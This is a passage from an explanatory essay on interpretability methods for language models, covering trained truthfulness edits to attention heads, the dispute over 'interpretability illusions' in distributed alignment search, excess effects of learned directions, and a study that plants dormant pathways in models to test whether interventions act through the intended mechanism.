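To find it, they needed a measure of what makes an edit good. They borrowed a training objective called IPO, which belongs to a family of methods for teaching chat models to favour preferred answers. For a question x with a truthful answer y⁺ and an untruthful answer y⁻, let π be the probability that the edited model gives an answer, and π₀ the probability before the edit. Training minimises this quantity, summed over all such pairs:

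[ log( (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) / (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²

The logarithm measures how far the edit has shifted the odds towards the truthful answer, and τ sets the target shift. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the loss is lowest when the edit multiplies those odds by e⁵, or about 148. The squared loss penalises overshooting the target as well as falling short, which limits how much the model changes.

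They also had to confine the edit to chosen heads. In each layer, the outputs of all 32 heads form one long vector o, and a matrix W turns it into the layer's addition to the stream, Wo. Wang and Veitch changed W by a rank-one matrix, the same kind of correction that ROME makes, built from two trainable vectors a and b:

(W + Wb aᵀ)o = Wo + (a·o)Wb = W(o + (a·o)b)

The last expression equals the output of the original W when (a·o)b is added to the heads' outputs, so this change to the weights is equivalent to editing the activations. The vector b corresponds to the truthful directions, and a·o corresponds to the strength α, except that a·o varies with the input. Setting b to zero for all heads except the chosen ones limits the edit to those heads.

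This restricts which heads the edit changes, but the edit's strength, a·o, still depends on every head in the layer. An edit at one random head uses 128 numbers in b to change that head's output and 4,096 in a to set the strength. It could therefore use information about truthfulness from another head in the layer, perhaps even one with a very accurate probe. Wang and Veitch mention that they could have used a constant strength, but they kept the flexible version because it comes closer to the best possible edit.

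### What the trained edits did

Wang and Veitch first trained an edit on all the heads in every layer, and the model's answers became almost perfectly truthful without becoming much less informative. They treat this as the best that tuning the entire model could achieve, although the edit changes only the matrices that carry the heads' outputs into the residual stream. Its success suggests that editing every head had earlier worked worse than editing a few because the original edit was weak. The earlier result is therefore weaker evidence that only a few heads are relevant.

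An edit trained on only the 16 selected heads did about as well as the edit on all heads. But edits trained on the random sets that had done so badly before often did just as well. Without this second result, the first would have looked like excellent evidence for the location claim.

Training an edit on 16 heads may allow so much freedom that the choice of heads matters little. To check this, Wang and Veitch picked 24 heads at random and trained a separate edit on each. Five of these edits performed as well as the edit on all heads, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. If the same proportion held across the model, about 210 of its 1,024 heads would work, though with a sample of 24 the number could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 90 to 410.

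The likely reason is the shared residual stream, through which a suitable vector from any of many heads could reach the same later computation.

Some heads are evidently better places to steer from than others, since only five of the 24 did as well as the edit on all heads. But high probe accuracy did not distinguish those five. So, as with the facts in GPT-J, the success of a trained edit gives no reason to think that truthfulness resides in the heads that the probes picked out.

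### Whether training changes the question

One objection is that training may create a way of producing truthful answers that the unedited model never uses, so successful steering wouldn't show which heads the model normally relies on. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which tests whether directions found by probes can steer a model, sets trained interventions aside because they answer a different question, whether the model can "be changed".

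The original edit is closer to what the natural-use claim requires, because it exaggerates a difference that a head already shows between true and false answers. If this makes the model more truthful, some later part of the model must respond to that difference, or at least to an exaggerated version of it. On this view, the selected heads' advantage under the original edit is still evidence about how the model works, and the trained edits show only that researchers can also use many other heads to make the model more truthful.

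Training can't create every ability at every location, which affects how much of the success at random heads it can explain. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to solve number puzzles, then optimised vectors to make correct final answers more likely. The most successful vector trained at the attention heads corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. These puzzles are an unusually hard case, because a fixed vector can't contain the solution to a puzzle the model hasn't seen.

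For the same reason, an edit at a single head is very unlikely to contain the answers to TruthfulQA questions outside its training set. It must mostly either bring out knowledge the model already has or teach a general habit that the test rewards, such as doubting popular beliefs. Calling the result a new ability therefore overstates what training adds, though it may be a new route to an existing ability.

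Wang and Veitch's explanation for the original failures at random heads is also weaker than it first appears. With thousands of labelled answers, the average difference between true and false answers at a head should be fairly easy to estimate unless it is very small. But if it is very small, the head carries little information about truth in that direction, which is what someone who thinks the selected heads matter for truthfulness would expect.

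Still, the original edit supports the natural-use claim only weakly. It shifts the heads' activations fifteen standard deviations from their unedited values, and a model's response to such a large change may be poor evidence of how it ordinarily operates. A failed edit is also hard to interpret. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, argues that an edit jointly tests the chosen location and whether the rest of the network lets the change take effect. In that study, several layers wrote the sign along a shared direction, so when an edit missed some of them, the others compensated. A random head might likewise have some role in truthfulness that the original edit could not reveal.

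The right edit for a test depends on the claim. To test whether truthfulness can be controlled only through certain heads, researchers need the most effective edit they can find at the other heads. The claim fails this test for Alpaca-7B. Such an edit is too powerful for testing whether the unedited model relies on certain heads, and a simple edit that keeps activations within their normal range would tell researchers more.

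### Other models and other selections of heads

The selected heads kept a small advantage over random heads on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which tests whether the model gives a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads might affect what the model "knows" without affecting what it writes, but they caution that this result is not rigorous evidence even for localizing what it "knows". A simpler explanation is that the trained edits brought the written answers so close to a perfect score that no set of heads could do much better than another.

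The nearest thing to a replication also used multiple choice. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, trained a constant vector for each chosen head, using pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. A constant vector can't read from other heads in the layer, so the comparison is cleaner in that respect. Their study appeared at about the same time as an early workshop version of the one by Wang and Veitch, so it is a parallel test and not a reply. These are the percentages of questions that each model got right:

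| | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.5 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| Original edit, heads chosen by probes | 29.7 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| Trained edit, random heads | 55.2 | 46.6 | 54.3 |
| Trained edit, heads chosen by probes | 56.7 | 57.1 | 56.5 |
| Trained edit, heads chosen by training | 60.5 | 58.1 | 56.7 |

For the last row, Yin and colleagues first trained a scaling factor for each head and kept the heads whose factors were largest.

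Most of the improvement came from training the edit. A trained edit at random heads did far better than the original edit at probe-selected heads, and it achieved 63% to 94% of the gain that training produced at the probe-selected heads. But the choice of heads still mattered, especially in Llama 2-7B, where probe-selected heads scored more than ten points higher than random ones. Yin and colleagues also trained truthfulness edits at heads selected for other tasks. This lowered the score by up to ten points, and in Llama 2-13B such heads could do worse than random ones.

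Probe accuracy seems a poor guide to which heads to steer, even for the simple edit. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected heads with a more flexible classifier than the usual probe. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their 48 heads had little overlap with the 48 that the original method selected. The original method lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%, while the new selection, which also adjusted the strength for each head, raised it from 40.2% to 44.4%. Zhan and colleagues think the original method failed there because Qwen's attention heads share some of their computation. The original method's advantage over random heads in one model therefore didn't show that its probes had found the best heads to steer, or that it would work in another model.

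Their results also fit the suggestion that better edits make the choice of heads less important. In three Llama models, their head selection added between 4 and 7 points with simple vectors but only about 1.4 with trained ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because the trained vectors already had well-chosen heads.

None of these experiments settles whether the truthful direction represents truthfulness. The original edit adds the same vector whatever the question, so the vector doesn't contain the answer to any particular question. Li and colleagues found that directions learned from TruthfulQA slightly improved LLaMA-7B on three other tests, including a rise from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. This suggests that the directions capture something more general than the quirks of TruthfulQA. But when Yin and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2-7B-Chat, its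 MMLU score fell from 40.3% to 37.3%, and its scores on two tests of general knowledge also fell. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a successful steering vector as a "control handle", and argues that showing the model represents the concept requires further evidence, such as transfer to other kinds of input.

Wang and Veitch argue from one model and one dataset that successful edits alone cannot provide evidence for localization, whatever the behaviour. Their example shows that even a nearly perfect edit can leave the location claim unsupported. But edits at other locations may succeed much less often for some behaviours than for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, and a successful edit would then be stronger evidence. To find out, researchers would have to train edits at random locations for each behaviour as carefully as they train them at the location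 they favour.

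## Copied directions that act through an unused pathway

Trained edits can write any vector that produces the desired answer, so their success is poor evidence of location. Activation patching can also mislead, even though it copies values that the model computed on a real input. Researchers now often copy just one direction of an activation and leave the rest unchanged, and they often find that direction by training. The resulting mixture may be an activation that the model never computes on its own.

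### Copying a direction, and learning which one

Suppose a model computes the activation h on one input, the base, and h′ on another, the source. Copying the whole activation replaces h with h′. Copying along a direction v of length 1 changes only how far the activation extends in that direction:

patched h = h + [(h′ − h)·v] v

Everything at right angles to v stays as it was in the base run.

One reason to copy a direction is that single neurons can be the wrong units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. Its weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if its two neurons add up to more than 1.8. Changing the input from (0, 1) to (1, 1) changes both neurons, from −0.34 and 0.94 to 0.60 and 1.28.

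If the first neuron stored the first input, copying that neuron's value from the second run into the first run should change the answer to "true". But the total becomes only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". Copying along a direction 20 degrees away from the first neuron's axis raises the total to 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the answer changes. The network stores the first input across both neurons, which researchers call a distributed representation.

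Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as activation patching in a transformed basis, meaning along new axes instead of neuron by neuron, learns such directions in four steps:

1. Write the hypothesis as a small algorithm. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, asked Alpaca-7B to answer "yes" only if a price lay between two bounds. One hypothesis was that the model checks each bound separately and stores the two results.
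2. Take a base and a source input, and work out what the algorithm would answer on the base if one of its variables had the value from the source.
3. Run the network on both inputs. Rotate the two activations, copy some of the rotated coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The network's own weights stay fixed.

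The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of input pairs on which the two answers match. In Alpaca, two hypotheses about checking bounds scored at least 0.85, the model's own accuracy on the task. Two rival hypotheses peaked at about 0.72, compared with about 0.60 for a random rotation. So training a rotation with 16.8 million parameters doesn't guarantee a high score.

Coordinates can score perfectly as a stand-in for a variable even when the model stores something else there. In a version of the language model BERT, Geiger and colleagues found coordinates that behaved on every training pair like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They then trained a second rotation, which split those coordinates almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so BERT had apparently stored the words there rather than the relation between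 them. The same check on a small network trained to compare pairs of objects found no such split, which is evidence that this network had stored the relation.

### Three hidden units

A small network illustrates the problem with copied directions. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units as x times (1, 0, 1), and combines them with the output weights (0, 2, 1). The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x, so the network returns its input.

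The first unit has no effect on the output because its weight is zero. The second could affect the output but is zero on every input. The third carries x through. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5:

| Copied from the source | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
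| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the last row, the direction must have length 1, so v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), which has a component of 4/√2 along v. The copy therefore adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, the same as the network's output for the source input.

The output is x′ for any base x and source x′. The patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x). The copy takes the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and puts half of it on the second, where the output weight doubles it. The third unit still holds the base value, so the output is x + (x′ − x) = x′.

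Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built this example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They call a direction like the first unit "disconnected" and one like the second "dormant". A researcher who found v by training would see perfect control and might conclude that the network sends x along v, when it seems to send x through the third unit. They call this an interpretability illusion.

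### Mary, John and an MLP block that does little

Their main example from a real model uses GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Given a sentence that opens with Mary and John going to the store and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already explained much of how it does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers, called name movers, use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

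Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in the space of that MLP block's 3,072 hidden activations that would make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They also trained a direction in the residual stream just after layer 8, and tested both on names, places, objects and a sentence template that they had kept out of training.

The measure was the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1 for "Mary", the correct name. A drop of 100% would make the two names equally likely, and a larger drop would make "John" more likely.

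| Copied part | Drop in logit difference | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Copying the learned MLP direction nearly halved the logit difference, but copying the whole MLP activation, which includes that direction, slightly increased the model's confidence in the right name.

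The third row shows how this can happen. The MLP block's last matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the hidden activation make no difference to the block's output. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, which corresponds to the first unit in the small network. The learned direction lay about equally inside and outside the null space. The part inside varied strongly with the order of the names but could not affect the output, while the part outside could affect the output but hardly varied with the order, and neither had much effect alone.

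The evidence for the residual-stream direction was much stronger. It kept most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the name movers don't read, and it nearly matched the direction that most affects the name movers' attention. Only the heads already known to write the signal added different amounts along it for the two name orders. These checks support the claim that the model naturally uses the direction, which control alone would not. The residual stream is also a safer place to look because everything that earlier layers contribute at that position has to pass through it, whereas the real signal can bypass an MLP block.

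Another experiment makes it hard to believe that the MLP direction reflects something the model learned. Makelov and colleagues fed the same inputs into an MLP block with random weights and used DAS to train a direction in it. They then added to the real block's output only the change that copying along this direction caused in the random block's output, so the random block contributed nothing without the copying. The direction DAS found there still reduced the logit difference more than the original one had.

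Makelov and colleagues expect directions that act through an unused pathway in almost any MLP block that lies between two parts of a model communicating through the residual stream. The block reads the stream, so some hidden direction in the null space of its output matrix will tend to vary with the signal. The output matrix can write in nearly any direction, so some other hidden direction can produce the same effect as the signal. Geiger and colleagues had seen a related effect in an untrained network. Distributed alignment search (DAS) could not raise accuracy above chance when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

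### Why a fact edit can do the same thing

The same reasoning applies to ROME's edits, which add a rank-one matrix abᵀ to the output matrix W of an MLP block. On a hidden activation h, the edit adds (b·h)a to the block's output. Copying along v from an activation h′ adds [(h′ − h)·v]Wv to the same output. Both interventions add a fixed vector scaled by one number computed from hidden activations.

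One can therefore build an equivalent edit from any copied direction. Let h be the activation on the base prompt. Set a to the vector that the copy adds, [(h′ − h)·v]Wv, and choose b so that b·h = 1. The edit then adds the same vector at that token. It also acts on every other token, but the difference in the model's answers was negligible when Makelov and colleagues tried this on facts in GPT-2 XL.

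Finding a direction that imitates a given edit requires a looser intervention, in which v can have any length and the activation's component along v is set to zero instead of to a copied value. This adds −(v·h)Wv to the output. To imitate an edit that adds (b·h)a, Wv must point along a, and v·h must vary in step with b·h. Adding a vector from W's null space to v changes v·h but not Wv, which leaves plenty of freedom to meet both conditions. In layers 20 to 35 of the 48, the imitation closely matched ROME, but without the null-space part it barely changed the probability of the new answer.

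This gives a concrete explanation for the finding by Hase and colleagues that edits work away from the traced location. An edit to a middle MLP block can succeed even if the block doesn't store the Eiffel Tower's location. The block needs an activation that identifies the Eiffel Tower and an output matrix through which the edit can add "Rome" to the residual stream.

Using a dormant pathway isn't a flaw in an edit, since editing is meant to change the model. The argument also doesn't rule out that the edited layer held the fact. The close match doesn't extend to the earliest layers, where edits to GPT-J also worked.

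### The case against calling it an illusion

Several developers of DAS responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They accept that such directions are common but deny that there is anything illusory about them.

Wu and colleagues object mainly to the test for illusions. In GPT-2 small, the sign of an illusion was that the effect shrank when the null-space part of the direction was removed. Wu and colleagues apply the same test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees is a sound place to intervene. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying with only the second part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The effect shrinks by 80%, so the third unit fails the test.

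By the same calculation, the suspect direction (1, 1, 0) keeps 40% of its effect, so the supposed illusion does better on the test than the third unit. Wu and colleagues add that Makelov and colleagues rescaled the remaining part to length 1, which they say makes the third unit look even worse. They are wrong about this, because rescaling restores the full effect of both directions. Their main point still holds, because both directions fail the test without rescaling and pass it with rescaling.

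Their general explanation is that inputs move a network's activations along certain directions, and nothing in training forces those directions to avoid the null space of the next matrix. In the small network, inputs move the hidden state along (1, 0, 1), which lies partly in the null space. A faithful distributed representation will usually contain a part that has no effect on later computation, and so will many ordinary neurons. Anyone who treats that part as a sign of error is assuming that the representation must line up with the directions that affect the next layer.

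They also question whether the third unit deserves its special status. Take (1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as the axes, each scaled to length 1. The network then computes

output = x − x + x

Each axis carries one x, and the second cancels the first. Copying along (1, 1, 0) replaces the first x with x′ and gives x′ − x + x = x′. On this description, the copy uses a pathway that was already active, and the network has two correct explanations. Wu and colleagues think multiple correct explanations will be common in complex networks, especially when the proposed algorithm is simple.

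Makelov and colleagues had largely conceded this for the small network. They rotate its hidden units so that (1, 1, 0) carries the input to the output and the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. The roles swap completely, so we cannot tell which description is right from the mathematics of the hidden layer alone.

Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The learned MLP direction switched the answer in only 4.2% of cases, in a model that gets about 91% of these sentences right. By their standard for DAS, a researcher with that result would have found nothing to report in layer 8's MLP block. They also object that the logit difference can drop by a large percentage when nothing important has changed. If the probability of "Mary" fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would drop by about 50%.

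For the facts in GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on that pair, so the direction might mean only "give the other prompt's answer".

### What is still in dispute

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment in GPT-2 small, they measured 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP activations. They too concluded that the MLP block carries hardly any information about the order of the names and that the signal comes mostly from attention.

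They disagree about whether 46.7% counts as a success. The near-tie is a fair warning about the measure, but GPT-2 small wasn't near a tie. It started with odds of 33 to 1, and a 46.7% drop in the log odds leaves between 6 and 7 to 1. Several heads send the signal together, so one part alone may be unable to switch the answer. Makelov and colleagues point out that three parts with this much influence could. Measuring accuracy guards against overclaiming, but it can miss a real partial contribution that doesn't switch the answer, as it did here.

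The objection to the fact experiments is right if the aim is to find how GPT-2 XL represents locations. It matters less for the link with editing, because an edit also targets one fact, and the algebra holds for any direction, even an overfitted one.

The deeper disagreement is about which parts of a network an explanation should mention. Makelov and colleagues treat attention heads and MLP blocks as real units because studies keep finding that they do different things. An analyst who mixes activations from several of them could make almost any direction look faithful. Wu and colleagues see no privileged axes within an activation and would regard a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

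Makelov and colleagues admit that two strong contributions might really cancel inside the layer 8 MLP block. They think this is unlikely, because the same cancellation would have to occur in block after block and because a random block works just as well. The second reason is stronger, because the random block by construction had no role in the unedited model.

We can assess the natural-use claim without resolving much of this. The MLP block passes almost no net signal about the order of the names to the rest of the model, whether it does nothing or does two things that cancel. The 46.7% therefore doesn't measure what the block ordinarily contributes. "Latent causal structure" may be a fair name for what the copy exploits, but it refers to structure the model *could* use, and the natural-use claim is about what the model does use.

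Some later researchers have taken precautions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) patches only in the residual stream. It also chooses subspaces that are nearly independent of one another, without considering how they affect the output.

### When a part does more than the whole

Copying the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small, which had passed every check, lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while copying the whole residual stream lowered it by only 123.6%. This gap is also puzzling, and Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask in *Whose Effect Is It?* where the extra effect comes from.

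Their answer starts from a sum. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to a small change in each direction. Copying along a direction d of length 1 then changes the output by

effect of d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

This holds to first order, treating the output as a linear function of the activation. The effects of copying each direction in an orthogonal basis add up to w·Δ, the effect of copying the whole activation. Copying one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying everything only if the other directions together move the output the opposite way.

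The three-unit network is linear, so the effects of copying along three orthogonal directions add up exactly to the effect of copying the whole hidden state. Copying the whole state moves the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Copying along (1, 1, 1) moves it by 8, to 9, although neither input produces an output above 5. Copying along the other two directions, for example (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2), moves it by −4 and 0, which gives a total of 8 − 4 + 0 = 4. The larger effect of copying along (1, 1, 1) therefore doesn't show that the network stores its input along that direction.

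How far a single direction can go depends on the angle θ between Δ and w:

largest effect / effect of the whole = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

In the small network, θ is about 72 degrees and the ratio is about 2.1. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the last state before the output (the "readout") in tasks with two possible answers, which would allow a ratio of about 3.3.

Whether a learned direction reaches that limit depends on its training loss. DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, so training favours directions with larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with a squared error that is smallest when copying the direction has the same effect as replacing the entire input. At the readout, copying the whole state has exactly that effect, so the correct reference value is known.

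They ran the comparison on fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and changed only the objective, keeping even the random starting directions the same. With cross-entropy, the learned direction had a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. With squared error, the learned direction's effect was typically within 3% of the whole-state effect.

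The second set of directions was trained to hit a target, so hitting it doesn't show that they are the right directions. But the comparison does show that experimenters partly choose the size of a learned effect, so a larger effect isn't a sign that a direction isolates a concept more cleanly. Testing on new examples doesn't help much, because the excess can come from a geometry that old and new examples share. Tanyel and Ayvaz still found the excess when they tested a two-name version of the Mary and John task on sentence templates not used in training.

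Researchers have to measure the reference value at each place inside the network. In six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy had a larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of replacing the input.

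In some cases, copying a learned direction had a much larger effect than copying the whole state. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B completed a verdict on a short film review containing "I cherished it". At the word "cherished" in layer 10, copying the whole state gave about 10% of the full effect, and copying the learned direction gave 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention patterns fixed, the learned direction's effect fell to 9%, so it had worked mostly by changing how much later positions attended to that word.

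They recommend a check in three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Copy the whole state at the same place, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and measure the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
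3. If copying the whole state has no clear effect but the learned direction does, don't take the result as evidence that the network uses that place.

They also advise repeating the measurement with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five runs of the model per test pair.

In GPT-2 small, copying the whole activation gave −8%, so the third step rules out the MLP direction as evidence of natural use. The second step reduces the claim for the residual-stream direction but doesn't reject it. The check would miss (1, 1, 0) in the three-unit network, because that direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge this limitation. Their check measures the size of an effect, and they leave open whether an effect beyond the whole-state value is an illusion or latent structure.

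A low value for the whole state doesn't prove that a place is unused, because several other places may hold the same information and the check covers at most two at a time. The check also requires a source run to copy from, which a steering vector or weight edit doesn't have. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that no comparable reference value yet exists for those interventions.

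## Hidden pathways planted in language models as a test

The check that Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend can flag an effect that is too large, but it will miss an effect of the right size that arises in the wrong way. Nobody can say how often this happens in an ordinary network, because nobody knows which successful interventions worked through the model's own computation. Researchers can avoid this problem by building an extra route to the answer into a model and observing which interventions depend on it.

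### Activations the model would not produce by itself

A successful intervention is much better evidence that a model naturally uses a mechanism if the model could have produced the edited activation by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, shows how easily interventions violate this condition. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box lined up with the axes avoids this for every pair of points.

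They found such divergence in language models too. They tested three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. All three produced activations that differed more from natural activations than natural activations differed from each other.

The methods can still be sound, because some divergence is harmless. It may not affect later layers, for instance because it lies in the null space of the next weight matrix. Later layers may also use only the sign of a number, so changing it from 5 to 2 makes no difference. Real models seem to tolerate other small changes too. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that models absorb small changes to natural activations, though they are more sensitive in some directions than in others. *Language Model Activations Inhabit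 Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that successive layers pull a displaced activation back towards natural ones.

Divergence is pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning some part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that reads four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes three hidden units:

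unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the units and answers "A" if the sum is above zero, and otherwise "B". There are two natural activations for each class. The average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this vector to the B activations should turn them into A:

| Activation | Hidden units | Sum |
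|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both edits succeed, but the edit to (0, 0, 1, 0) works entirely through unit 3, which is zero on every natural input. The edit to (0, 0, 1, 1) produces exactly the hidden-unit values of a natural A, so from that layer onwards the network does what it ordinarily would. Both edited activations are about 0.87 from their nearest natural neighbours, so this distance doesn't distinguish the edit that uses the network's ordinary computation from the one that doesn't.

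Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited activation back into the region between the natural A activations. In the bad case, this moves the activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where the sum falls to zero and the edit stops working. They take this as confirmation that the hidden pathway was responsible. However, the good case moves to the same point and also stops working, so the remedy here removes a real success along with the false one.

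A hidden pathway can also change the answer only in contexts that researchers don't test. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and finding every case would require testing every context.

Whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim. The change's route through unit 3 matters a great deal for the natural-use claim but not for the influence claim. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS training that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones, and in Alpaca a small penalty did this without lowering accuracy. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and they acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell the two apart.

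### Planting a pathway

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models to make the problem testable: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models have to continue "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is" in an agreement task, and "The king from Paris said that" with "he" rather than "she" in a pronoun task. An intervention changes the activation at one token and layer, and it succeeds if the model switches to the answer for a paired prompt, such as one about a queen.

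A planted unit reads the input to an MLP block a few layers after the edited one. It computes

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the block's input at the last token and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value that u·x reaches on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes u·x past b, the unit becomes active and can change the answer.

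They planted 24 units at a time. Half read directions along which natural activations vary a lot, so an oversized change can activate them. The other half read directions along which natural activations hardly vary, like the dormant direction in the three-unit network discussed earlier. The pathways came in four kinds, depending on where the units sent their output:

- Silent: new units write their output into the model directly.
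- Hijack: the units drive one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed: the units drive 64 existing neurons.
- In-range: the units drive 128 existing neurons, but each neuron stays within the range it covers on benchmark prompts. Only the combination of values is unusual.

Silent, hijack and distributed pathways are "unit-visible", because an observer could notice individual units outside their usual range. In-range pathways are the harder test.

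Liu and Chen could switch off the planted units to tell which interventions depended on them. They counted a successful intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it stopped giving the expected answer once the units were off. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, some of which had nothing planted, for comparison. The interventions included copying whole activations, adding average differences at up to five times their natural size, and several versions of DAS.

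### Distance at the edited place

Researchers sometimes defend an intervention by showing that the edited activation stays close to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, reports that its interventions in Gemma 3 left activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals. It also reports that activations moved about equally far at several positions, while the effect on the output was specific to one of them. These results are good evidence that the interventions did not simply disrupt the model, but weaker evidence against a hidden pathway, because its effect could also be specific to one position.

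Liu and Chen tested whether closeness to natural activations identifies the right mechanism. One measure was the distance from the edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour. Another, local-PCA distance, fits a flat surface through nearby natural activations and measures how far the edited one lies from it. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect measure scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

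On the pronoun task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. On the agreement task, neither measure exceeded 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change is often enough to alter the decision through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success tends to need a larger change. If so, the scores below 0.5 partly reflect how strong they made the planted units. But the measures were unlikely to do well in any case, because they respond to harmless and pernicious divergence alike.

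The same measures score much better when the comparison also includes failed interventions. Nearest-neighbour distance then scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying interventions in which the planted pathway supplied over half of the model's preference for its answer. Anyone who validated it that way might reasonably trust it, although it fails on the successful interventions that researchers cite as evidence.

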